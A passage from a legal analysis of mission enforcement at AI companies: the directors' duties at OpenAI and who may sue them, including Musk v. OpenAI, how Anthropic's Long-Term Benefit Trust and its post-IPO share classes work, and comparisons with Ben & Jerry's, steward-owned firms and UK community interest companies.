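Directors could not properly argue that a higher share price would help the Foundation's charitable work, because the Foundation is a shareholder and the clause excludes shareholders' financial interests, with no exception for charities. The sums could be large, because the Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed and could bias the committee itself.

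The nine directors on both boards might try to use their majority at the Foundation to reduce the committee's authority. They would have to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change. They would also be acting as charity directors, and overriding a written warning about a specific danger comes close to the "palpable and identifiable threat" in *Oberly*. There is no public sign that OpenAI has released a model over the committee's objection. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback.

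Dropping the promise to stop competing with a safer project would be a harder case. Suppose a careful rival is clearly ahead, and OpenAI's directors decide that the company will not stand aside for it or anyone else. Standing aside could make OpenAI Group's shares almost worthless. Under the ordinary balancing duty, that loss would be a good reason to refuse. But if the promise is a safety matter, the directors are not allowed to consider the loss.

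In the OpenAI Charter, the company promises to leave the race and help the other side if a careful rival with compatible values is about to reach AGI. There is a good argument that this promise is a safety matter, since the Charter explains it by the danger of a race that leaves no time for precautions. The board could reply that whether to stay in business is a question of corporate strategy. Because the scope of safety matters is undefined, neither position is absurd, and most of the company's value would depend on which one a court accepted.

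The Foundation's directors would have to ask whether continuing to race threatened the charity's purpose. They could doubt that the rival was as careful as it claimed, and a judge would seldom overrule an honest doubt, provided it was informed. Directors would be in a strong position if they had commissioned a serious assessment of the rival, but could lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they had voted without looking into the matter.

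The last decision is to raise a great deal of capital, based on the argument that only a leading company can serve the mission. OpenAI made this argument in its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general. Its lawyers wrote that GPT-3 had needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. They argued that companies with no charitable mission would overtake OpenAI if it did not get more money, and added that many potential investors had stayed away because of its unusual structure.

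A court would almost certainly allow a simple sale of shares on these grounds, because PBC directors may pursue returns anyway, charity directors may raise money for their purpose, and fundraising is not usually a safety issue. But the argument has no obvious limit. If only the leader can serve the mission, anything that keeps OpenAI in the lead also serves it, including faster releases and weaker control by the nonprofit.

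The argument also depends on a small change of wording. The letter describes the mission as being "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity", while the certificate says "ensure". Falling behind means failure if OpenAI's task is to develop AGI, but falling behind a careful competitor might be harmless if the task is to ensure that AGI goes well. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, taking the second view: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Directors who argue that OpenAI must lead should therefore have to explain why the mission would suffer if someone else led.

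The terms of the investment matter more than the amount. If investors demanded releases by fixed dates, the board's decision would be about safety as well as finance, and the mission-only clause should apply. If they demanded the Foundation's power to appoint directors, the Foundation would give up its main means of pursuing its purpose, in a deal where most of its directors sat on both sides. A court would then have grounds to examine the deal closely, even if it accepted that OpenAI needed the money.

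### Does a vague mission bind anyone?

A sceptic would say that a mission this broad binds nobody, because directors can always find a reason that fits it and courts will not judge how good that reason is. The people in power then decide what the mission means. Fried and Reiter (2026) object to this power on behalf of investors in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic take money from people who want profits, then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. By their account, only the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had tried this before, and it failed. If investors cannot predict how the guardians will use their discretion, the public cannot either.

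The sceptic is right about most ordinary decisions, but even a broad purpose excludes some acts. OpenAI's Foundation could not use its assets to enrich its directors' friends, just as the hospital in Los Angeles could not pay pensions to nuns who had never worked there. Nor could it switch to an unrelated purpose, such as staging opera. Its directors could not openly resolve that AGI should benefit only shareholders, or only the citizens of one country. These limits may seem obvious, but they matter because a board under heavy pressure from investors or a government might want to cross one.

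The mission also affects the record a court will read. Directors who expect a lawsuit ask for advice, write down their reasons and keep forbidden reasons out of their emails. This can become a formality, with lawyers drafting minutes that repeatedly mention humanity. Still, somebody has to put their name to the stated reason and may later have to defend it under oath. Not for Private Gain expressed the hope that the attorneys general would require the Safety and Security Committee to document its important decisions as it made them, which is better than letting directors reconstruct their reasons afterwards.

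Vague wording also makes it easier to use outside evidence, such as the OpenAI Charter and the old tax returns, against a board. In *Oberly*, Fred's siblings relied on a 1966 letter in which their father said he hoped that later generations of the family would help manage the foundation. The court gave the letter no legal weight because the certificate was clear, but said the letter might have helped to interpret the certificate if it had been ambiguous.

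A broad mission therefore binds directors only in extreme cases and leaves them free in the rest, where boards make most of their decisions. A drafter who wants to bind directors more tightly would do better to name the interests they must ignore, list the decisions to which that rule applies, and require them to write down their reasons before they vote. A longer or more inspiring statement of purpose is unlikely to achieve this.

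## Who may sue, and by when

A court can examine what directors did only if someone with standing, the legal right to bring the claim, sues before a deadline. Very few people have standing to sue the directors of OpenAI's two corporations. Elon Musk, a former director who had given the nonprofit $38 million, took OpenAI to trial in 2026 and lost because he had sued too late.

### OpenAI Group's shareholders

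OpenAI Group's directors must balance the mission against other interests, but most of the people the mission is meant to benefit cannot enforce that duty. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Section 367 lets shareholders sue if they together own at least 2% of the shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

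The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion at the time of the verdict. If every share is worth the same, the 2% stake needed to sue while the company is unlisted would be worth about $17 billion. An investor with $1 billion of shares at that price would own about 0.12% and would need seventeen others with equal stakes to join the case. After a listing at the same value, the required stake would fall by a factor of about 8,500, to $2 million, which one shareholder could hold alone or two hundred could reach together with $10,000 each.

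While OpenAI Group is unlisted, only its largest shareholders can sue alone. These include the Foundation and Microsoft, but neither is likely to sue to enforce the mission. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be deciding whether to sue themselves. Microsoft, like any other large investor, might sue to protect its investment, but it has little reason to argue that the company should earn less. Employees and smaller investors could pool their shares, but they would first have to find one another and accept that winning might lower the value of their stock.

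The threshold keeps out people who buy a single share to sue. Once a company is listed, a campaign group with a rich supporter could easily buy $2 million of shares, as could a hedge fund that thinks the board is too slow to release models. A listing would therefore expose OpenAI's directors to lawsuits from shareholders with opposing complaints.

New shareholders could not easily challenge old decisions. Such suits are often derivative, meaning a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The Delaware Code's *Stockholder's derivative action; allegation of stock ownership* requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the disputed transaction, or to have inherited it from someone who did. Someone who first buys shares at a listing therefore could not bring a derivative suit over the October 2025 restructuring.

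Even a successful plaintiff would probably get no money from the directors. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, section 365 does not treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty if the directors had no conflict of interest, so a company can excuse them from paying damages. A plaintiff can more realistically seek a court order that changes the decision. Shareholders also have an advantage in gathering evidence, because section 366 entitles them to a report at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit. The company does not have to publish that report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

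The 2% rule may not apply to OpenAI Group's safety clause. Section 367 covers actions "to enforce the balancing requirement", and the clause replaces balancing with a duty to consider only the mission. A small shareholder could argue that a suit over the clause enforces the certificate, so it needs no minimum holding. OpenAI would probably answer that the clause is a special version of the balancing duty. A drafter could reduce this doubt by stating in the certificate who may enforce such a clause.

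### Acts beyond the corporation's powers

Directors who act against a corporation's stated purpose act without authority, but section 124 of the Delaware Code limits who can use this against them. It provides that an act is not invalid merely because the corporation had no power to do it. The lack of power matters in only three kinds of case:

1. A shareholder asks a court to stop the act.
2. The corporation, or shareholders suing on its behalf, claims compensation from the directors or officers responsible.
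3. The attorney general asks a court to dissolve the corporation or stop its unauthorised business.

Suppose OpenAI Group signed a contract with a data-centre company, and OpenAI Group's certificate did not allow that contract. A shareholder could ask the court to set it aside. The court could do so if both companies were parties to the case and it thought the result fair. It could also compensate the data-centre company for its losses, but not for the profits it had expected.

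A shareholder who wants a court to block a deal should ask before the deal closes. A blog at Widener Law describes a Delaware case in which a shareholder alleged that directors had approved a merger that violated the company's certificate. Because the shareholder had not asked the court to stop the merger, the judge concluded that section 124 barred any challenge to the merger itself. The claim against the directors for breach of duty survived. The result surprised the blogger, who had always understood section 124 to cover only acts outside a corporation's powers. Other judges may prefer that narrower reading. If they don't, a shareholder who finds evidence of a violation after the deal closes can sue the directors but cannot undo the deal.

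The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders. For corporations like it, the Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024) generally replaces "stockholders" with "members". OpenAI's directors are members under its founding bylaws but not under its founding certificate. If a court followed the bylaws, a single dissenting director could ask it to stop an act outside the charity's purpose, but if it followed the certificate, only the attorney general could. OpenAI may have resolved this contradiction in later versions, but drafters should avoid it because it could determine whether a dissenting director can sue.

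### Directors who sue their colleagues

California has let a charity's directors sue one another since a dispute at a medical college in the 1960s. The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons taught osteopathy, a branch of medicine that emphasizes muscles, bones and treatment by hand. In 1961 most of its trustees set out to turn it into a conventional medical school, applying for accreditation by the mainstream medical bodies and renaming it the California College of Medicine. Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23, arguing that the college had raised money for osteopathy and could not use it for something else.

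The state's attorney general had reviewed the plan and decided not to act, and he maintained that nobody else could sue without his consent. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, Traynor (1964), writing for California's Supreme Court, let the three trustees' suit proceed. He reasoned that an attorney general may not hear of misconduct at a charity and may be too busy to pursue it, and that trustees are in the best position to learn of it.

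The attorney general's reasoning supported this argument. He had declined to sue because the change would not harm the public interest, a test Traynor called "clearly incorrect". The correct test was whether the college was using its assets for the purpose for which people had given them. An official can apply the wrong test in good faith, so a charity is safer if someone else can also sue.

The trustees in the majority warned of harassing lawsuits. Traynor answered that trustees are few and already responsible for running the charity, so letting them sue would not open the courts to everyone. One judge dissented because he thought the statutes gave the job of bringing such suits to the attorney general alone, and that only the legislature should change them. The ruling allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether the college had broken its trust. The three trustees who sued still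 had to prove that conventional medicine differed enough from osteopathy for the change to matter.

In 1978 California's legislature gave directors an express right to sue. Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code allows the corporation, a member, an officer or a director to sue for breach of a charitable trust. Whoever sues must notify the attorney general, who may join the case.

A majority can weaken this right by removing a director who uses it. The philanthropist Conrad Prebys left much of his money to a foundation with five directors, including his partner, Debra Turner. As at OpenAI in 2016, the directors were also the only members. Prebys had cut his son out of his trust, and the son was preparing to contest this. Over Turner's objection, the other four directors supported a settlement that eventually cost $15 million, including taxes. She sued them in May 2017. That November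 the four nominated one another for re-election but not her, and she lost her seat. Two lower courts then ruled that she could not continue the suit because she was no longer a director.

In *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), a unanimous California Supreme Court reversed that decision. The court held that a director needs to hold the seat only when the suit begins. Otherwise, the people accused of wrongdoing could end a case by voting out the director who brought it, and few directors would sue. The court did not decide whether Turner could also continue as a former member.

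The ruling would not have helped the OpenAI directors who gave up their seats in November 2023, since they had not sued before leaving. The Restatement, an influential summary of charity law that Guerrero cites, would go further and let a former director sue if she lost her seat for trying to address harm to the charity. Helen Toner might have tried to rely on this rule, but OpenAI could have replied that she had agreed to leave.

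The California rules may not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which operates in the state but is a Delaware corporation. Section 5142 is part of California's law for its own nonprofit corporations, and courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among directors. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, could not be sure that the section would let them sue. *Holt* gives them a better argument, because Traynor relied on the general law of charitable trusts, years before the 1978 statute, and cited courts in many other states that took the same view. The cases he listed as additional support included one from Delaware, *Cannon v. Stephens*. A California judge might apply the same principle to charitable assets in the state.

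No court appears to have settled the point. If the nine directors on both boards voted to give up the Class N stock, Kolter or Christiano could try suing in California, but OpenAI would have serious grounds to seek dismissal. It would be safer for them to file before the next board election, in case *Turner* applies. A Delaware charity can give its directors more certainty by stating in its certificate that they may sue and that losing their seat does not end the case.

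### Donors, employees and the public

Donors usually cannot sue over how a charity uses their money once they have given it. Section 5142 makes an exception for anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the charity's assets. A donor has a reversionary interest if the gift must be returned when a condition fails, for example if the charity drops its original purpose. Someone who gave $1 million without conditions and now dislikes what the charity does has no such interest. A founder who wants donors to be able to enforce the mission could therefore invite early donors to attach written conditions, though this would give each of them some power over the charity later.

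California's list of who may sue includes officers but not ordinary employees. The hundreds of OpenAI employees who forced out the board in 2023 by threatening to resign could not have sued over the mission as employees. Employees who own shares in OpenAI Group can sue its directors on the same terms as other shareholders, but they would risk their jobs, and enforcing the directors' duty might reduce the value of their shares.

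Members of the public need the attorney general's permission to sue. In California, a person can apply to become a relator, a private plaintiff who sues in the name of the people of the state. According to Guerrero, the relator has to give the proposed defendant a copy of the application and 15 days to object, provide a $500 bond and find guarantors for the costs. The attorney general can rewrite the complaint, take over the case or drop it at any stage. A well-funded group can thus do work that the state has no staff for, but only if the attorney general is willing to let the case proceed. Most of OpenAI's critics have no standing of their own, which is why Not for Private Gain petitioned two attorneys general instead of suing.

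### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a rival, xAI, in 2023. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. OpenAI and Microsoft were also defendants. He claimed that OpenAI had used gifts for something other than their purpose (breach of charitable trust) and that the defendants had kept gains that rightly belonged elsewhere (unjust enrichment). He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and an order undoing the 2025 restructuring, according to the Free Press Journal.

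Musk's standing was open to question. He had been off the board for about six years, so he could not sue as a director. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) noted that his $38 million had reached OpenAI through an intermediary, so OpenAI could argue that the intermediary was the real donor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nonetheless let the claims go to a jury, which means she had not ruled that he lacked standing. Her decision also suggests that OpenAI's Delaware incorporation does not by itself keep a charitable-trust claim out of a California court. The decision offers other donors limited encouragement, since one trial judge's rulings do not bind other courts, and few donors who sue a charity helped to found it.

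By late April 2026, Musk and OpenAI were at trial in Oakland, where they disagreed about when he should have realised what was happening. OpenAI argued that the law gave him three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner. It had announced its for-profit arm in March 2019.

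Each claim in Musk's lawsuit had its own cut-off date, counted back from when he sued. According to International Business Times, the earliest cut-off, in August 2021, applied to the first count. The third count's was in November 2021 and the second's in August 2022. A claim was too late if the harm came before its cut-off and Musk knew or should have known about it.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They took less than two hours (WNYC, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She adopted the verdict the same day. She said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

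Musk said he would appeal to the federal Ninth Circuit, calling the result a "calendar technicality". An appeal would be difficult because when he should have known is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by good evidence. It is unclear whether he has filed it. The Ninth Circuit appeal that International Business Times reported in July is from a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

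The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits on their verdict form. They therefore did not decide whether:

- OpenAI held Musk's gifts in a charitable trust, or broke such a trust;
- Altman, Brockman or Microsoft profited unjustly;
- the mission allowed OpenAI to build a large for-profit business;
- the 2025 restructuring was lawful.

After the verdict, both sides made accusations that the jury had not ruled on. Musk said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

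The case shows the risk of relying on private lawsuits to protect a mission. OpenAI moved away from its original structure over several years, and each step was easy to defend when it happened. A supporter who sues over the first step looks unreasonable, but waiting until the pattern is clear may mean missing the deadline. The pension fund in the Moelis case had a similar problem because it sued nine years after the company signed the agreement. A drafter can help by requiring the company to send a dated notice of each important change to everyone with the right to sue. The notice starts the time limit for suing, but it also makes the start date clear.

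### How long the state has

California's attorney general has ten years from the time a claim arises to sue to enforce a charitable trust, under section 12596 of the state's Government Code. The table compares this with the three-year limit in Musk's case, assuming that time runs from the day of the event.

| Event at OpenAI | Three-year limit ends | Ten-year limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Announces its for-profit arm, March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2029 |
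| Adopts the current mission in its certificate, April 2020 | April 2023 | April 2030 |
| Completes the restructuring, October 2025 | October 2028 | October 2035 |

A private plaintiff may have longer to sue if they could not have known about the event at the time. They still need standing, which the attorney general has automatically. The longer limit makes sense because the public cannot be expected to watch a charity the way a business partner would, and a new attorney general may disagree with the last one.

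Musk's defeat therefore does not prevent California from suing over the same events. The state was not a party to his case, and most of OpenAI's history falls within the ten-year limit. OpenAI would have other defences, starting with the attorney general's agreement in October 2025 not to object to the restructuring. The verdict also may not protect the restructuring from private claims, because the restructuring took place after Musk first sued. A new plaintiff could argue that it was a separate breach with its own three-year limit, while OpenAI would call it a continuation of changes publicly known since 2019.

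### Should more people be able to sue?

Musk's lawsuit is also a good argument for keeping standing narrow. He sued a direct competitor of his own company and asked the court to remove its chief executive. OpenAI's lawyers called this a tactic to slow a rival. Musk denied it, though The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* observed that the timing of his filings "did little to dispel" the idea. A defendant in such a case has to hand over documents and have its executives testify, even if it wins.

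Open standing would be especially unworkable for OpenAI, because its mission is to benefit all of humanity. One person could sue OpenAI for releasing a model too early, and another for withholding the same model from people who needed it. A company in that position would probably settle with the most persistent plaintiff. If that plaintiff were a competitor, the settlement would be unlikely to serve the mission.

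Because few others have standing to sue, most enforcement falls to the state attorney general, who has very little time for any one charity. The California Attorney General (2022) told the court in *Turner* that he supervised well over 100,000 organisations. He also acknowledged that he could not "work alone" and could not know a charity's affairs as its directors do. According to his office's 2021 guide, charities registered in California held over $850 billion in assets, and by 2026 investors valued OpenAI alone at about that much.

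Directors know far more, but they often approved the decision themselves, and those who object may lose their seats. Large shareholders can afford a lawsuit but seldom want a company to put its mission ahead of their returns. Rivals may have the strongest motive to sue, but a judge has good reason to distrust them. Under these rules, a board could depart from its mission for years while nobody was both willing and able to sue.

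A drafter can choose a middle course between this and letting everyone sue. Traynor trusted minority trustees because they were few and had a duty to the charity, and the same can be true of people outside the board. A Delaware charity could appoint, say, five members with no financial interest in the business and no power over its daily affairs. Its certificate could entitle each member to notice of major decisions and allow any one of them to ask a court to stop an act outside the charity's purpose. It should also prevent the directors from removing members, or the first one to sue may lose their position, as Debra Turner did.

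## Giving someone outside the board a veto

A veto takes effect earlier than a lawsuit. A person with standing can usually sue only after directors have decided something, and then has to persuade a judge. If directors need an outsider's consent to change a mission, or if an outsider can replace them before they change it, they have to persuade that outsider first. This applies to a new board as well as the old one.

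Who holds a veto matters more than how it is worded. The OpenAI Foundation has vetoes through its Class N stock, but most of the people who would use them also sit on the company's board. A good veto holder has nothing to gain from approving a decision and can't be removed for blocking one. The second condition is harder to meet, because founders usually want a way to remove an outsider who turns out to be foolish, and a later board can use it to remove one who is just inconvenient.

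### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic gave an outside trust the power to choose directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees whose terms are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. When Anthropic closed its Series C round in 2023, it amended its certificate to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The stock lets the trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the number grew over time and as the company raised more money. The trust was due to choose a majority of the board by 2027, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique.

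The trust has little power besides this. Class T stock pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy under the company's stock market filing. They can advise and can change the directors. For example, their stock gave them no vote when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

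The power to choose directors can still work as a veto over the mission's text, because shareholders cannot vote on an amendment until the board proposes it. If Anthropic's directors planned to propose deleting the company's public benefit purpose, the trustees could replace the directors they had elected with others who would vote no, provided the trustees heard about the plan in time and were willing to act. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that Anthropic must notify the trust in advance of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares.

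An empty seat can weaken this power considerably. In early October 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust had the right to fill four. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of those. Jay Kreps had resigned from the fourth in May, and the trustees had not replaced him, so the trust had gone about five months without the majority it was entitled to. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. With three directors on each side, a vote could tie, and loops found that the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to supervise, then gets to break the tie.

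The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat. A drafter could also prevent the problem by giving the empty seat's vote to the remaining trust-elected directors until the trustees fill the seat.

### Who chooses the trustees, and who can make them act

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic has said they consult the company when they do. The trust is therefore self-perpetuating, like OpenAI's nonprofit board, and can drift in the same way. Of the five original trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. Another of the five, Paul Christiano, is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

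The other trustees that month were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the fifth seat was empty. The blogger thezvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be a little unfair, since the trustees' main job is to pick directors and experience of large institutions helps with that. But trustees who know little about AI will depend on Anthropic to tell them when something is wrong, and the company also has a say in choosing new trustees.

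If the trustees neglect their job, very few people can take them to court. The trust is a purpose trust, which means it exists to pursue a goal and has no named beneficiaries who could sue. Instead, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

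Neither the company nor its long-standing investors are natural defenders of the public. The company would be suing the trustees, who choose most of its directors. Long-standing investors have the money for a lawsuit, but they are more likely to complain that the trustees cost them profits than that the trustees were too lenient with the company. An outside body, such as a university or a safety institute, could have been given the same right to sue, and it would have had less reason to care about the share price.

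### Can anyone overrule the trustees?

Anthropic's trust includes what the company calls "failsafe" provisions, which let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company presented the trust as an experiment that might need correcting, and it designed the required majorities to rise as the trust gained power. The provisions are a sensible precaution against trustees who become captured or eccentric, since nobody votes them out.

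*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details or publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If investors could easily reach the supermajority, the trust would last only as long as they tolerated it. AI Lab Watch later obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware and discussed it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The certificate disclosed the votes needed to change parts of the arrangement and contained nothing alarming. AI Lab Watch counted this as "a small positive update", but its main concerns remained.

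Anthropic amended its certificate again in September 2026. loops read the new version and found no provision that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares requires the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. On paper, this addresses much of the critics' worry about the certificate.

But the certificate doesn't settle the matter, because the trustees also operate under a trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published as of early October. loops presumed that this agreement contained a way around the trustees' veto. If a supermajority can rewrite the agreement to replace the trustees, the new trustees could give the consent that the certificate requires, and the certificate would offer little protection. The certificate also refers to a voting agreement that the trust seems to have joined, which could restrict whom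 the trust appoints. That agreement was also unpublished at the time. The secrecy is hard to defend. A company may have good reasons to keep commercial contracts private, but outsiders cannot rely on a safeguard if they don't know how many votes it takes to remove it.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Founders and guardians often lose their special rights when a company lists, but Anthropic kept the trust, whose share has no expiry date, and added a second group of people who can block public shareholders' votes.

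Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock. The public can buy Class A, with one vote per share. Class N, which has the same economic rights but normally no vote, belongs mainly to strategic partners, including Amazon and Google. The single Class T share belongs to the trust, and its directors together make up a majority of the board. The remaining two classes have no economic value:

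- Class F is one share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.
- Class E belongs to employees other than the founders and votes only on certain limited matters.

The founders' votes do not depend on their wealth. Lichtenberg reported that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. On those figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They would keep 50.1% of the general vote even if they gave nearly all of that away, and each has pledged to give away 80%. Issuing new shares does not dilute the Class F vote either. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to cast the Class F votes, they are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

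Deleting Anthropic's mission would therefore normally require the trust's directors to propose the amendment and the founders to vote for it. Requiring both groups protects the mission better than requiring either one alone. Neither group needs outside money the way OpenAI's board did in 2024, although the founders' wealth still depends on the company.

On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This favours staff who have promised to give up part of their gains, though they may still want the shares they give away to be worth more.

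If thezvi is right, the power to abolish the trust now lies mainly with insiders. That should reassure people who feared that investors would abolish it for profit, but less so people who worry about the founders. At OpenAI in November 2023, the staff sided with a popular chief executive against the board that had dismissed him. Anthropic has given much the same coalition a lawful way to defeat its trustees. One defence is that the coalition would probably win anyway, and a vote does less damage than a threat of mass resignation. Still, trustees considering whether to dismiss Dario Amodei's allies from the board would first have to consider how employees would vote.

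The balance of power changes once the founders leave. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would keep its right to choose most directors, and Class A holders would decide the other seats and general questions. The trust should therefore be most powerful after everyone who wrote the mission has left the company. A written mission most needs protection then, but the trustees may also be people no founder ever met.

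### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's has tested an outside guardian for much longer than any AI company. Unilever, the consumer-goods group, bought it in 2000 for $326 million. In the merger agreement, Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's its own board, with primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept responsibility for finance and operations and could appoint a minority of the directors. The independent directors chose their own successors.

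This division worked well enough while the two sides could tell the mission from the business. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded in June 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, who could keep selling there. The independent board called this a breach of the merger agreement and sued. Unilever could equally call it an operational decision, since it concerned who made and distributed the product.

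A federal judge in New York declined to stop the sale while the case was pending, because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The parties settled that December. The board had the right to go to court, which most guardians of a mission lack, but the sale would have been completed long before a court could have ruled on the merits.

In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by suppressing its public statements in support of Palestinians. In March 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had decided to remove its chief executive, David Stever, over his commitment to the social mission, without the consultation that the merger agreement required. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying that the company had lost the independence it had been promised.

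The dispute then shifted from the board's powers to its membership. Unilever was separating its ice-cream business into a new company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which included Ben & Jerry's when it split off in December 2025. Magnum said that the chair of the independent board, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria for serving, citing an investigation by outside advisers. Mittal rejected this and refused to resign. In December, new governance rules limited directors to nine years, which ended the terms of Mittal and other long-serving members. The dispute continued into 2026.

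Magnum had a respectable argument for the nine-year limit. Under the UK's corporate governance code, a director's independence also comes into question after nine years, and a board that nobody can refresh may become a clique. But Magnum introduced the limit during a lawsuit. A parent company that can add eligibility conditions at that stage can remove the directors who are suing it, without touching the clause that lets independent directors choose their successors.

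The West Bank decision fits Fried and Reiter's complaint that self-appointed guardians give away investors' profits. The same history also supports the opposite complaint, that the guardians were too weak. They did not control the budget, the chief executive or the sale of a whole national business, and they eventually lost control of their own membership. A drafter should write the outside seats' qualifications, term lengths and grounds for removal into the original agreement, and require the outsiders' consent to change them.

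The Ben & Jerry's case is also relevant to Anthropic. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, as Ben & Jerry's independent directors did, and Anthropic takes part in the choice. The trust agreement determines whether Anthropic or its stockholders can add new conditions for serving as a trustee.

### Veto shares

Some companies give the veto to an organisation that does almost nothing else. In steward-owned companies, which are most common in Germany, people active in the business hold nearly all the votes but may not sell the company for their own profit or take its profits out. Those votes would normally let them abolish these rules, so they give an independent foundation a share that typically carries 1% of the votes. The share lets the foundation veto a sale of the company or a change to the ownership rules, but gives it no say in anything else.

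Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees and other climate projects, adopted this arrangement in 2018. Its founder, Christian Kroll, and his co-owner gave a veto share to the Purpose Foundation, which holds such shares in a number of companies. If Kroll's successors all wanted to accept a very good offer for Ecosia in 2040, the foundation could still block the sale. It would get none of the money from a sale.

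The veto covers only a sale of the business or a change to the clause, so the foundation needs few staff and has few reasons to quarrel with the company. It rarely has to judge whether a decision is good for the mission. The Ben & Jerry's board, by contrast, had to argue about statements, suppliers and foreign markets, and each argument gave the parent company a reason to want the board gone.

The same narrowness limits what the veto can do for an AI company. An independent foundation with a veto over sales and amendments could have stopped OpenAI's 2024 plan to end nonprofit control. The veto would not stop a board from releasing a dangerous model or interpreting its mission loosely. Funding is also a problem, because investors who cannot profit from a sale or take dividends will want loans or capped returns. OpenAI dropped its caps because it could not raise the capital it wanted on those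 terms.

The foundation also governs itself, so its directors may one day stop caring about steward ownership. It helps a little that the foundation looks after many companies, because giving way to one would damage its reputation with all of them.

### The UK's asset lock

A legislature can hold the veto itself and leave a regulator to apply it. Since 2005, people in the UK have been able to form a community interest company (CIC), a limited company for businesses that serve a community. Every CIC has an asset lock, which bars it from transferring assets for less than they are worth, except to another body with a similar lock or for the benefit of the community. Its total dividends to private investors are capped at 35% of its distributable profits. When it closes, whatever is left after paying creditors and returning shareholders' capital goes to another asset-locked body.

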